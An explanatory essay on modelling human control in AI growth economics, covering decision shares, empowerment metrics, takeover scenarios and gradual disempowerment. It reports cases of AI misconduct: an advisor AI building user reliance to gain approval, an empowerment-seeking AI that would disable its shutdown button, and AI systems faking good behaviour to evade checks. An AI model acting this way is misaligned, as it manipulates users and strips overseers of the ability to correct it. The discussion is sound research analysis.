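# Modeling human control as a state variable or constraint in AI growth models

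## How do growth models weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and what do they leave out?

A growth model is a small system of equations that describes how an economy's output and consumption change over time. Economists use such models to ask how far people should push advanced AI, which could make the world many times richer but which many researchers fear could also cause human extinction. They usually score a future by whether humanity survives and how much the survivors consume. The models almost never include human control, meaning how far people still steer what happens, so a future in which people live in luxury but decide nothing gets an excellent score.

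Whether that is a flaw depends on why one values human control. Some people value having a say for its own sake, while others value it because people in charge can notice a mistake and undo it. Economists already have the tools to model either view, though few published growth models use them for this.

### The planner and the yardstick

These models center on a planner, an imagined decision-maker who picks the policy with the highest social welfare. Economists use the planner to ask what would be best for everyone, leaving aside rival companies, rival states and elections.

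To compare policies, the planner needs a number for how good life is at each level of consumption. Economists call this number utility, written u(c), and assume that each extra dollar of consumption adds less to it than the last, so an extra thousand dollars does a lot for a poor family and next to nothing for a billionaire. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly these gains shrink. If γ = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount however rich people already are. If γ = 2, with today's consumption set to 1, the first doubling adds 0.5 to utility, the next adds 0.25, and all further growth, up to infinite consumption, adds only another 0.25. Most of the results depend on whether utility has a ceiling like this, which it does when γ is above 1 but not when γ equals 1.

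Later welfare usually counts for less. With a discount rate ρ (rho) of 3% a year, a good year of life fifty years from now counts about 22% as much as the same year today.

Risk enters the models through the hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If the hazards over a period add up to H, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−H). In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

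### Jones's simple model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, put these pieces together in about the simplest way possible. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that T years of AI use make consumption per person grow at a rate g per year, so that today's consumption c₀ becomes c = c₀·exp(gT). Each year of use also carries a hazard δ (delta) of human extinction, so humanity survives with probability exp(−δT). Death counts as zero utility. If humanity survives, people consume c for ever after. The planner picks the T that maximises

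exp(−δT) · u(c₀·exp(gT)).

Population size and the discount rate only multiply this expression by a constant, so they don't affect the best T.

Now let the AI run for one more year. Consumption rises by a fraction g, which is worth g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. Against that stands a probability δ of losing everything, and everything is worth u(c). Continuing pays as long as the gain is larger than the expected loss. The planner stops where the two are equal, which after rearranging gives

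u(c) / (u′(c)·c) = g / δ.

The left side, which Jones writes as v(c), is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. American valuations put the life of a 40-year-old with perhaps forty years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6 today. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same $10 million to show that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The rule is to use AI until v reaches g/δ.

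Jones sets g at 10% a year, about five times the growth rate of the United States over the past 150 years, and δ at 1%, so g/δ is 10. With log utility and today's consumption again set to 1, u and v both equal 6 + log c. For this to rise from 6 to 10, log c must rise by 4, which takes T = 40 years at 10% a year. Over that time, consumption grows about 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about one in three.

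Jones reports only this optimum. Working out the formula at other values of T shows how flat the top of the curve is:

| Deployment T | Consumption (today = 1) | Chance of survival | Utility if humanity survives | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 6 | 6.00 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 82% | 8 | 6.55 |
| 40 | 55 | 67% | 10 | 6.70 |
| 60 | 403 | 55% | 12 | 6.59 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 37% | 16 | 5.89 |

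In Jones's model, halving the deployment period T from 40 to 20 years cuts the extinction risk from 33% to 18% and lowers expected welfare by only about 2%. If the model leaves out even a modest downside of AI use, including it should therefore change the best T a lot.

The result also depends heavily on γ. At γ = 2, the utility function that fits v = 6 today is 7 − 1/c, so v = 7c − 1. v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. That takes 4.5 years of AI use and brings a 4% risk of extinction, compared with 40 years and 33% under log utility.

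If the hazard δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below today's v of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on (T = 0). γ doesn't affect this result because Jones sets v at 6 today whatever γ is. The break-even hazard is 0.1 divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. With log utility, raising the hazard from 1% to about 1.7% is enough to cut the use of AI from forty years to none, and no one can measure the hazard anywhere near that precisely. Jones acknowledges this, calling the two values "completely made up".

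### What T measures

In Jones's model, T is the intensity with which society uses AI, measured in years' worth of use. T = 40 therefore means taking on forty years' worth of AI use, not running the AI until the 2060s and then switching it off, so "deployment" describes T better than "duration". All the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The planner chooses T, humanity faces a single draw, and the survivors move immediately to the new level of consumption and stay there. A society that packed forty years' worth of use into five calendar years would get the same score as one that spread it over a century, which is also why the discount rate drops out.

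In Jones's other model, consumption grows year by year, and the extinction risk comes once, at adoption. To get 10% growth instead of 2%, the planner would accept a risk of up to 35% with γ just above 1, but only 4.9% at γ = 2 and 1.9% at γ = 3. Even an immediate jump to infinite consumption would raise those last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because utility has an upper bound.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 with 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that extra years of life are in the same units as extinction risk, so they are not subject to diminishing marginal utility as consumption is. The same reasoning applies to human control, because once people are rich, extra consumption adds very little to welfare, and anything that affects welfare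 in another way can determine whether the risk is worth taking.

The simple model assumes zero risk at T = 0, which makes stagnation perfectly safe. This is a weakness unrelated to control. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead use a hazard that depends on the level of technology, so a world stuck at today's level keeps facing today's dangers forever. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. Jones's T = 0 is therefore best read as "no added risk from AI", with other dangers still present.

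### Rich and powerless

Jones worries in his introduction that humans could be "left behind or even annihilated", but his model includes only annihilation. Suppose two worlds both survive T = 40, and everyone in them consumes 55 times as much as today. In one, people still run their governments, companies and courts. In the other, AI systems run all of them and nobody can change that. Both worlds get a utility of 10, compared with 6 for the present. Jones doesn't make this comparison, but it follows directly from his formula.

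Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe something close to the second world in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In what they call the Hollow Economy, measured activity grows explosively while humans gradually lose control. Consumption statistics for such an economy would look very good.

The gap is easiest to see in a paper that takes loss of control seriously. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, lay out the future as a tree with four forks:

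- Transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁.
- If it arrives, it takes over with probability p₂, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing with probability p₃.
- If its goals are good at first, it fails to correct them when circumstances change with probability p₄.

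The probability of doom is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ and p₄ cover whether its goals are bad or can't be corrected. If each of these is one half, the probability of doom is 19%. There is a 50% chance that transformative AI never arrives and a 25% chance that it arrives without taking over. The remaining 6% is the "cornucopia" branch, in which an AI with good and correctable goals runs everything and the economy grows explosively.

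So the best branch on the tree lies on the far side of an AI takeover, which they expect to be irreversible. Their reason for placing it there is that slow human decisions would hold growth back. They then score each branch with the welfare integral

∫ exp(−ρt) · u(C(t)) · M(t) dt,

where C(t) is consumption at time t and M(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive. Nothing else goes in. In cornucopia M stays at 1 and C grows at perhaps 20 to 30% a year, so cornucopia beats the branch without a takeover at every parameter setting. It has to. The two differ only in how fast consumption grows, because the integral has no place to record who is in charge.

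Yet Growiec and Prettner define doom as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and they list the loss of agency and purpose among the harms that could build up under AI rule. Their mathematics allows only two ways to treat people who survive without power. They can count the case as doom, which scores zero, the same as extinction, or as survival, which is scored by consumption. Neither option fits disempowerment in the sense of a lasting loss of human control, in which people survive and may be well off, as in the cornucopia scenario.

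They could reply that nobody knows the true form of u, which they openly acknowledge, and that C can be read as shorthand for everything people care about. An AI with good goals would then look after people's wish to have a say along with their other wishes. This works for many goods but is much harder to apply to control, because an AI that irrevocably takes every key decision cannot also give people the power to take them. If control matters only for what it brings about, the integral is fine as it stands. If control also has value of its own, cornucopia involves a loss that their figures leave out.

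Those figures depend on γ in the same way as Jones's, so the missing cost would matter most where they allow the most risk. Under log utility, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction for a chance at cornucopia. At γ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%.

Other recent models use different criteria but have a similar gap. In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, with a probability of 75% over an 18-month burst of AI progress at full speed. The model treats this loss as all-or-nothing, so it doesn't distinguish a society that has handed over half its decisions from one that has handed over none. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead scores outcomes by how long and how well people now alive can expect to live.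 If superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately lengthens the average life as long as the risk of universal death is below 97%.

A graded measure of human control exists outside growth economics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation could fail, has an index of effective human agency from 0 to 1, and separates this from the probability that people lose their agency permanently. A society can score low on the index for a while and recover.

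### Where control could go in

In an economic planning problem, a choice variable is something the planner sets directly, a state variable is a quantity inherited from the past that today's choices change, and a constraint is a condition that every permitted plan must meet. Growiec and Prettner's problem has one of each. The planner chooses consumption. Capital is the state variable, since this year's machines are left over from earlier years. The constraint is the accounting rule that each unit of output can go to either consumption or new capital.

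Human control behaves much more like capital than like a choice variable, which textbooks usually call a "control" in an unrelated sense of the word. A planner cannot directly set next year's level of human control, because it depends on the authority, skills and institutions people still have and on how their use of AI this year adds to those or wears them down.

Jones's simple model has no state variable in the strict sense, because everything in it happens at once. Human control can still be added as a quantity h, which equals 1 if people steer events as much as they do today and 0 if they do not steer at all, and which falls as AI deployment rises. What the planner should do about h can be specified in four places in the model.

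Control can be included in welfare by writing utility as 6 + log c − ω(1 − h), where the control weight ω (omega) is the welfare lost if h falls from 1 to 0. Enough extra consumption then makes up for losing control. Bostrom's model already has a similar term, a quality weight on life after superintelligence, although he uses it to make that life better. If the weight were cut to half its present-day value to represent lost control, the acceptable risk of death would fall only from 97% to 94%, because 1,400 years of life at even half quality is worth a great deal. A welfare term protects control only to the extent that its weight is large relative to the other terms.

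Human control, h, can go into the ranking of goals. Under lexicographic priority, the planner compares options on control first and considers consumption only to break ties. No increase in consumption, even a 55-fold one, can make up for the smallest loss of h.

Human control can also enter the model as a constraint. The planner maximises Jones's original expression but may not choose any T that takes h below some control floor. Control above the floor adds nothing to the objective. Gan uses a rule of this type, but he limits the monthly chance of losing control altogether. He reports this risk alongside the value of AI services to customers, without converting one into the other.

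The last place h can enter is the hazard rate, δ, which would then depend on h instead of being fixed at 1%, on the theory that people who can still intervene will stop some disasters before they become irreversible. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate rises with the level of technology and falls when the planner gives up consumption for safety, and h could be added to that formula as another safeguard. Control would then have no value of its own. The planner would keep it only as long as it lowered the risk by enough to justify the sacrifice it required, and would give it up if another safeguard lowered the risk as much with less sacrifice.

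## What quantity could stand for human control?

A growth model that includes human control, h, needs a way to calculate it. The candidate measures come mostly from computer science and from studies of how people work with AI. Some measure who makes which decisions, and others measure how many different goals people could attain. For the same society, one measure can put h near the top of the scale while another puts it below the middle.

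### Counting decisions

Suppose a society faces 100 consequential decisions a year, and people make all of them today. After the society deploys AI, people make 40 and AI systems make the other 60. People have the right to veto 50 of those 60, but in practice they overturn one.

The simplest measure is the decision share, the fraction of consequential decisions that people make themselves:

h = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

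Here dᵢ is 1 if people make decision i and 0 if an AI system makes it, and wᵢ is the importance of the decision. A more generous measure sets dᵢ to 1 whenever people could veto the decision beforehand or reverse it afterwards. A stricter one gives credit only for vetoes that people use. With equal weights, the results are:

| What counts as human control | Calculation | h | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
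| Making the decision | 40/100 | 0.40 | 0.60ω |
| Making it or being able to veto it | (40 + 50)/100 | 0.90 | 0.10ω |
| Making it or overturning it in practice | (40 + 1)/100 | 0.41 | 0.59ω |

The last column shows the welfare loss, calculated with the term ω(1 − h) from the extended version of Jones's model. The loss is six times as large under the decision share as under the veto measure, although both describe the same society.

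If AI systems already make some decisions today, dividing the new share by today's share keeps the starting value of h at 1. Today's share needs careful measurement because several parties can contribute to one decision. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on agentic AI, reports counts from project work of who proposed an option and who selected it. AI made 16.9% of the proposals about goals or scope and 55.4% of those about methods or parameters, but 6.1% to 9.2% of the final choices. People therefore controlled less than half of the method decisions if control means proposing, and 85.5% if it means choosing. The decision share normally uses the final choice, which overstates the control of people who only pick from options written by an AI.

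### When approval becomes a formality

Neither 0.90 nor 0.41 measures the veto well. If people overturn one decision out of 50, perhaps nobody reads the proposals, or perhaps the other 49 were fine.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway. They distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety). For example, a boiler powerful enough for a blizzard doesn't help if its settings never let it run at full power. By this test, a veto that people would use against a bad proposal adds to h even in a year without bad proposals, while a veto that nobody would ever use adds nothing.

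To find out what people would do, one can plant bad proposals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests this for decisions that AI companies promise not to delegate, and the measure is the share of deliberately flawed proposals that staff override. If q is this catch rate, the society above has

h = 0.40 + 0.50q.

A catch rate of 70% gives 0.75. The veto measure's 0.90 comes from assuming that people catch every bad proposal (q = 1). The 0.41 comes from assuming that they catch one in fifty, which would be right only if all 50 proposals had been bad.

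Planted errors don't cover competent proposals that people wouldn't want, which also matter to someone who values having a say for its own sake. To cover these, reviewers can record their own choice before they see the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists formulas for such data, including the agreement fraction (how often the final decision matches the AI's) and the switch fraction (how often people who first disagreed switched to the AI's choice). In the example, the agreement fraction is 49 out of 50, or 98%, whatever the reviewers first thought. The switch fraction is 95% if they initially disagreed with 20 proposals and then accepted 19 of them, but zero if they initially disagreed with only the one they overturned. A high switch fraction could still mean that the AI had better arguments, so the paper also lists a measure of over-reliance, based on correct choices that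 people changed to wrong ones, which works only where someone knows the right answer.

A veto must also take effect. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who disputes an AI's diagnosis. If the software can overrule the doctor's correction, the doctor has no real authority, and the decision shouldn't count towards h at all.

### Following advice

The 40 decisions that people make themselves look safer, but they may be following an AI's advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only talk. In each round the person does what the advice directs with probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes with use:

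next round's ε = (1 − a)ε + b(1 − ε),

where a is the rate at which reliance fades and b is how strongly the AI's message builds it. If b is 1% and nothing fades, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 63% of the time after 100 such messages.

Oberman defines a person's power as the best result they can guarantee whatever the advisor says. In the simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and alone would always choose the hard one. With an advisor, they can guarantee only 1 − ε per round, where ε is the rate at which they follow advice. The same correction turns the decision share of 0.40 into 0.40(1 − ε), so if people follow advice on half of their decisions, the share falls to 0.20. Official records would still list a human decision-maker for the full 40% of decisions. ε should cover only plain compliance, since Oberman's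 model leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own.

People are free to ignore any single message, as the usual reply points out, but an AI optimised for user approval can do better over a long relationship by building reliance, even if this slightly lowers approval now. With Oberman's example numbers, building reliance is worthwhile for the AI in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. A low ε at launch therefore doesn't guarantee a low ε later, so h needs to be measured repeatedly. An outside cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee people can lose, and short enough sessions remove the incentive to build reliance, but neither restores what people have already lost.

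It is better to leave the benefits of good advice out of h, because they already show up in consumption. Oberman's overall index of disempowerment does give credit for an advisor that helps, and a critic could object that following good advice isn't a loss.

### Power as the ability to attain goals

Human control could also be measured by what people could bring about if they wanted to, rather than by counting decisions. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) designs such a measure as an objective for AI systems, so that an AI would work to increase people's power without guessing what they want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives most of the measure's mathematical form from axioms.

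The calculation starts with a list of goals that a person might conceivably have, each a condition that the world could satisfy. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, discounted for delay. It takes into account the person's mistakes and the behaviour of other people and the AI. Individual power, measured in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

Someone who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The exponent ζ (zeta) is above 1, which penalises unreliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which offers four outcomes at 50% each, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. If ζ were 1, both choices would be worth 1 bit.

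Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 for its symmetry. A person who can pick any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and a person facing one fixed outcome has zero. With ζ = 2, a person whose outcome is drawn purely at random from k possibilities has exactly −log₂ k bits.

Computing h from I requires choosing a unit. Suppose a person can reliably attain any of 1,024 goals today (10 bits) and only 32 after AI deployment (5 bits). Then h is 0.5 if measured in bits but 0.03 if measured by the number of goals. The control weight ω would have to be set for the chosen unit.

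The metric works in a toy world. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, a simulated robot that learned to increase a person's power fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Applying the metric to a whole society would require a model, which nobody has, of how everyone would behave given every goal they might have.

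A deeper disagreement with Oberman is over whether to count power that depends on the AI's cooperation. Heitzig and Potham calculate C(g) from how the AI actually behaves, so a helpful AI adds to human power. If an AI ran everything but reliably granted any of 1,024 requests, people would have the same 10 bits as before. Oberman's measure counts only what people could secure if the AI turned against them, which might be nothing. Growiec and Prettner's cornucopia, in which a benevolent AI rules irreversibly, could thus have h near 1 on Heitzig and Potham's measure and near 0 on Oberman's.

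The guarantee is closer to what people usually mean by control. Heitzig and Potham themselves find that, under most parameter settings, an AI pursuing their objective would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working. As a partial fix, they suggest calculating power on the assumption that the AI may at some point break down or become corrupted.

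### One person holding all human control

If a single ruler makes all 40 human decisions, the decision share is still 0.40. The best answer is to measure power person by person and then combine the results in a way that penalises inequality. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combined power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIᵢ),

where Iᵢ is the power of person i and ξ (xi) sets the strength of the penalty. With ξ = 1, a person with no choices adds 1 to the sum, a person with 5 bits adds 1/32, and an all-powerful person adds nothing. A smaller sum means a higher P, so the way to raise P is to help the weakest.

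If four people have 5 bits each, the sum is 1/8 and P is 3. If one of them has 20 bits and the others have none, average power is still 5 bits, but the sum is about 3 and P drops to −1.6. To get h, we can use the level of power that would give the same P if everyone had it. In the second case that level is 0.4 bits, so if everyone has 5 bits today, h falls to 0.4/5, or 0.08. Using this level also avoids a problem with P, which drops by one bit whenever the population doubles, even if everyone keeps the same power.

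In 2025, Heitzig and Potham set the strength of the penalty at ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. No gain to one other person who already has such a choice can then make up for the loss of that last choice. The 2026 paper generalises this. Gains to k other people, each starting with 1 bit, can't make up for the loss as long as k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1 that covers only one other person, so two people who each rise above 2 bits can outweigh the victim. Protecting everyone against the gains of 8 billion others would take a ξ of about 33. But at that level P depends almost entirely on the weakest person alive, and a single prisoner could determine h for the whole world. A moderate ξ is more sensible, and choosing it is a moral judgement.

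The 2026 paper also combines power over time and across uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ βᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^r],

where E is the average over possible futures, Pₜ is combined power in period t, and β is below 1, so that later power counts for less. η (eta) penalises uneven power over time and r, which Heitzig and Potham write as ρ, penalises uncertainty. With a single period and both set to 1, a certain P of 4 bits gives L = 4. An even gamble between 0 and 8 bits gives only about 1. When r is 1, the 2026 measure ranks futures exactly as the 2025 one does. Jones's simple model has a single outcome that lasts for ever, so P is enough there.

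Adding up individuals' power gives the wrong result for elections, however. Suppose a million voters choose between A and B. The formula averages over what everyone else might want, so for any one voter, each result has a probability of about one half. With ζ = 2, the voter's power is log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit. If an AI replaces the election and always picks A, each voter gets A for certain and B never, which is worth 0 bits, so abolishing the election raises everyone's power by one bit under this formula.

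The electorate as a whole, by contrast, could have had either result by voting together, so its power falls from 1 bit to 0. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could instead define the power of groups over collective goals and combine those figures. That option is essential for measuring who steers a society.

### Minor decisions and constitutional ones

With equal weights, a change to the constitution counts as much as the choice of a paper supplier. Suppose instead that one of the 100 decisions is constitutional and has a weight of 101, while the other 99 have a weight of 1 each. If the constitutional decision is among the 40 that people make, the decision share is 0.70. If an AI makes it and people make 40 of the others, the share is 0.20.

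The weights are hard to defend in detail. Chin and colleagues sort decisions into strategic, tactical and operational ones, but a decision's level varies with the person and the circumstances. Hiring one driver is routine for a delivery company but may be strategic for the driver. Finding food is usually routine, but not during a famine. Giving up low-level control can also be harmless. For example, a shepherd can let the dog handle each sheep and still decide where the flock goes.

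Counts are also easy to manipulate. Splitting each of the 60 AI decisions into ten smaller ones lowers the unweighted human share from 40% to 6%. Goal-based measures have the same weakness, because some goals come in many more variants than others. Heitzig and Potham propose treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but this doesn't settle how finely to divide the states.

A short list of high-level decisions, fixed in advance, is more robust than a full set of weights. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests such a list for AI companies, with large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns as examples. A society's list might cover its constitution, war, the public budget and, above all, which decisions to delegate and when to take them back. If the list had ten entries and people decided eight of them, h would be 0.80 no matter how many routine choices they had handed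 over.

A list can miss the combined effect of many small delegations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how each delegation could be reasonable on its own while together they weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions, so that people keep formal authority after losing real influence. Checking the catch rate q for the decisions on the list would reveal some of this loss.

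### Whose control?

A person, a company and humanity as a whole can each gain or lose control separately. Chin and colleagues point out that a government can use AI to strengthen its own control at its citizens' expense. Everyone can also lose control at once. They cite a figure that three providers accounted for 88% of companies' use of large language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so one failure could hit many firms together.

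In Jones's model, h has to measure humanity's control, because the planner chooses one T for everyone and the loss of control relevant to that choice is over decisions people make jointly. A person's freedom to choose a job or a route to work is also valuable, but it can survive when humanity has no control over its future, so it would need its own variable. The variable h also cannot measure the control of whichever group is strongest, because a dictatorship with obedient AI would then score 1.

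A workable h is therefore humanity's share of high-level decisions, reduced to account for advice people follow and vetoes they wouldn't use, and reduced further if only a few people hold the power. Suppose the 100 decisions above are all high-level and power over them is widely shared. If people follow advice on a quarter of their own decisions and catch 70% of bad proposals, h is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.65.

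## How does deploying AI erode control, and what does keeping it cost?

To plan for human control, h, a planner has to know how it responds to AI use. Economists call the equation for this a law of motion. For capital it is simple: next year's machines are this year's machines, minus those that wear out, plus those that firms buy. The same bookkeeping for control gives

next year's h = this year's h − control lost to AI + control rebuilt.

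In Jones's simple model, where everything happens at once, the law of motion reduces to a curve that gives the level at which h settles for each deployment T. Published growth models offer almost no such curves for control, so the ones below are illustrations. The simplest is a straight line,

h = 1 − κT,

where the erosion rate κ (kappa) is the control lost per year of AI deployment. With κ = 0.02, each year of use removes 2% of today's control. At Jones's optimum of T = 40, h is 0.2, and at T = 50 it reaches zero and stays there. Nobody has measured κ, and 0.02 is as made up as Jones's values for growth and risk.

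Each year of AI use might instead remove 5% of the remaining control, which gives h = exp(−0.05T). Half of today's control is gone by T = 14, but some always remains. The yearly loss, which is constant on the straight line, falls here from 0.05 in the first year to 0.007 in the fortieth, so a society that has already used AI for decades has little control left to lose by continuing.

Control could also hold up over a wide range of AI use and then collapse at a tipping point. The right shape for this relationship depends on why people lose control.

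### Competition and sheer volume

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any AI system having to rebel. For example, suppose one firm's managers approve every large purchase, while a rival lets an AI system do the buying, which is faster and eventually better. The first firm loses business until it drops the approvals or closes. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure in government and culture. They also expect the pressure to start early, because people stop training for work that AI will soon do, which leaves fewer people able to do it.

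Kulveit and colleagues think the losses of control would reinforce each other. A government has less reason to listen to its people if it relies on taxes on AI profits rather than on their work. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend some of the gains on influencing policy and public opinion. If so, human control (h) falls slowly at first and then faster with each further year of AI use. They describe this only in words and don't estimate its speed.

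Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this account pushes in the same direction. In real societies, people organise, others organise against them, and countries adopt a technology at different speeds, so a trend can slow, split or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and answer that people would have to resist through the state and public opinion, which the companies would by then be influencing.

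In a law of motion for human control, h, resistance belongs in the term for rebuilding control. People resist with the control they still have, so this term should shrink as h falls. Early resistance then achieves much more than late resistance, and if this dependence on h is strong enough, there is a tipping point beyond which resistance no longer works.

Control can also shrink without anyone taking decisions away from people. If people make the same number of decisions each year, while each year of AI use adds 5% to the total, the human share falls as exp(−0.05T), the same slowing curve as above. This affects h only if high-level decisions multiply too, which is doubtful because a country still has one constitution and one budget however many AI systems it uses.

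### Too few people who can check the work

Even a firm that wants to keep people in charge needs people who can tell good work from bad. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* builds a model around the shortage of such people. The cost of checking a task is

wage × time until mistakes show up ÷ the checker's experience.

A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years to show up, so the investment costs far more to check. More computing power makes AI work cheaper but not human checking. In the model's basic version, the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage rises in proportion to effective computing power, until it reaches 100%. If computing power grew by a fixed amount with each year of AI use, and nobody checked the automated tasks, h would follow the straight line. If computing power grew by a fixed percentage instead, the line would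 bend downwards.

Experience follows its own law of motion. It grows with the time people spend on routine work or deliberate practice, and a fraction of it fades every year. If people spend half their time on routine work and 5% of experience fades each year, experience settles at 0.5/0.05 = 10. If AI then takes over four-fifths of the routine work, experience falls towards 0.1/0.05 = 2, and checking the same task eventually takes five times as much effort. Half of this decline takes about 14 years, so a firm that stops hiring beginners can seem safe for a decade because its veterans are still there.

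Checking also speeds up the replacement of the experts who do it, because their corrections become training data for the AI. Firms could have one AI check another, but if the two tend to miss the same errors, most of the work will pass with those errors still in it. Firms could detect this by planting errors, since the catch rate q would be low however many checks they recorded.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study another source of human influence, people's choice of which AI systems to restore after a failure. If people favour systems that have helped them, helpful systems can spread even though helping uses resources. In the model, this influence weakens as AI systems learn to restore themselves. It can weaken even without better technology, as more AI systems share a limited amount of human help. People may also stop checking which systems deserve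 help, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits.

Lo and Zhao find that penalties must be strong enough to deter bad behaviour, but not so strong that faking good behaviour or evading the checks works better for the AI systems. Their model tracks which systems multiply, so it doesn't give a curve for h. But it suggests that people could keep the formal right to switch systems off long after that right has stopped influencing how the systems behave.

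### Fading skill and tipping points

People who stop doing a task get worse at it, which gives them a reason to delegate more of it. Several models from 2026 turn this loop into equations. Let S be human skill, D the share of work that people delegate and K the skill of the AI, each between 0 and 1. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that skill changes at the rate

L(S + 0.01)(1 − S)(1 − D) − F·S·D,

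where L is the speed of learning and F the speed of forgetting. People learn only from work they still do, and they learn faster if they already know something. Delegation rises when the AI is better than they are and when other people delegate.

In simulations of this model, human skill settles above 0.80 when AI skill is below 0.80, but at 0.59 when AI skill is 0.85 and at 0.16 when it is 0.90. A modest improvement in AI can therefore eliminate most human skill. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, after an effect in ecology where a richer food supply destabilises predator and prey populations. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI left them with 92% more skill than in the baseline simulation.

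The cliff is less certain than it looks from these figures. It appears when Park and colleagues simulate many people subject to random shocks, but in the underlying equations a fully skilled society remains stable for any AI skill below 1. The threshold also moves between 0.82 and 0.92 as the assumptions vary.

The evidence is also thin. Park and colleagues estimate the speed of forgetting from data such as endoscopists' detection rate for precancerous growths, which fell by 21% after 12 weeks of AI help. A single before-and-after comparison is enough to estimate that speed but not to test the model. A broader fit to school mathematics scores in 15 countries uses internet access as a proxy for delegation, and many other things changed in schools over the two decades it covers.

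Park and colleagues estimate AI skill from benchmark scores relative to human experts, which allows a better test. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025, so AI has been past the supposed cliff for years. If the model is right, human skill should now be falling steeply in professions that delegate freely to AI, and researchers could check whether it is.

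If people stop delegating, skill can recover in Park and colleagues' equation, although they also describe the collapse as nearly irreversible. Starting from zero skill, with D held at zero, skill reaches one half after about 4.6/L years. At a learning speed of 10% a year, that is 46 years, roughly a working lifetime. The harder problem is getting unskilled people to stop delegating to an AI that is much better than they are.

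Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove that a similar loop has two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation, and that the starting point determines which one occurs. In their standard example, the AI's skill is 0.5. A person who is equally skilled keeps learning if they begin by delegating less than a third of the work, and eventually loses the skill if they begin by delegating more. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the limit for the same person falls below 11%. The AI's help may improve results at first in either case, so early success does not reliably predict whether the person will keep the skill.

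The tipping point disappears if delegation stays fixed. In the same example, people who always delegate half the work end up with a skill of one third, and those who always delegate a fifth end up with two thirds, whatever their starting skill. This is one argument for firm limits on delegation, since people who adjust it according to recent results can lose all their skill.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, gets a tipping point from a different assumption. Here z is adaptive capacity, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and it is hard to rebuild once mentors and good routines have gone. In Battu's worked example, z changes at the rate

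4pz²(1 − z) − (1 − p)z, with p = 0.85 − 0.6a,

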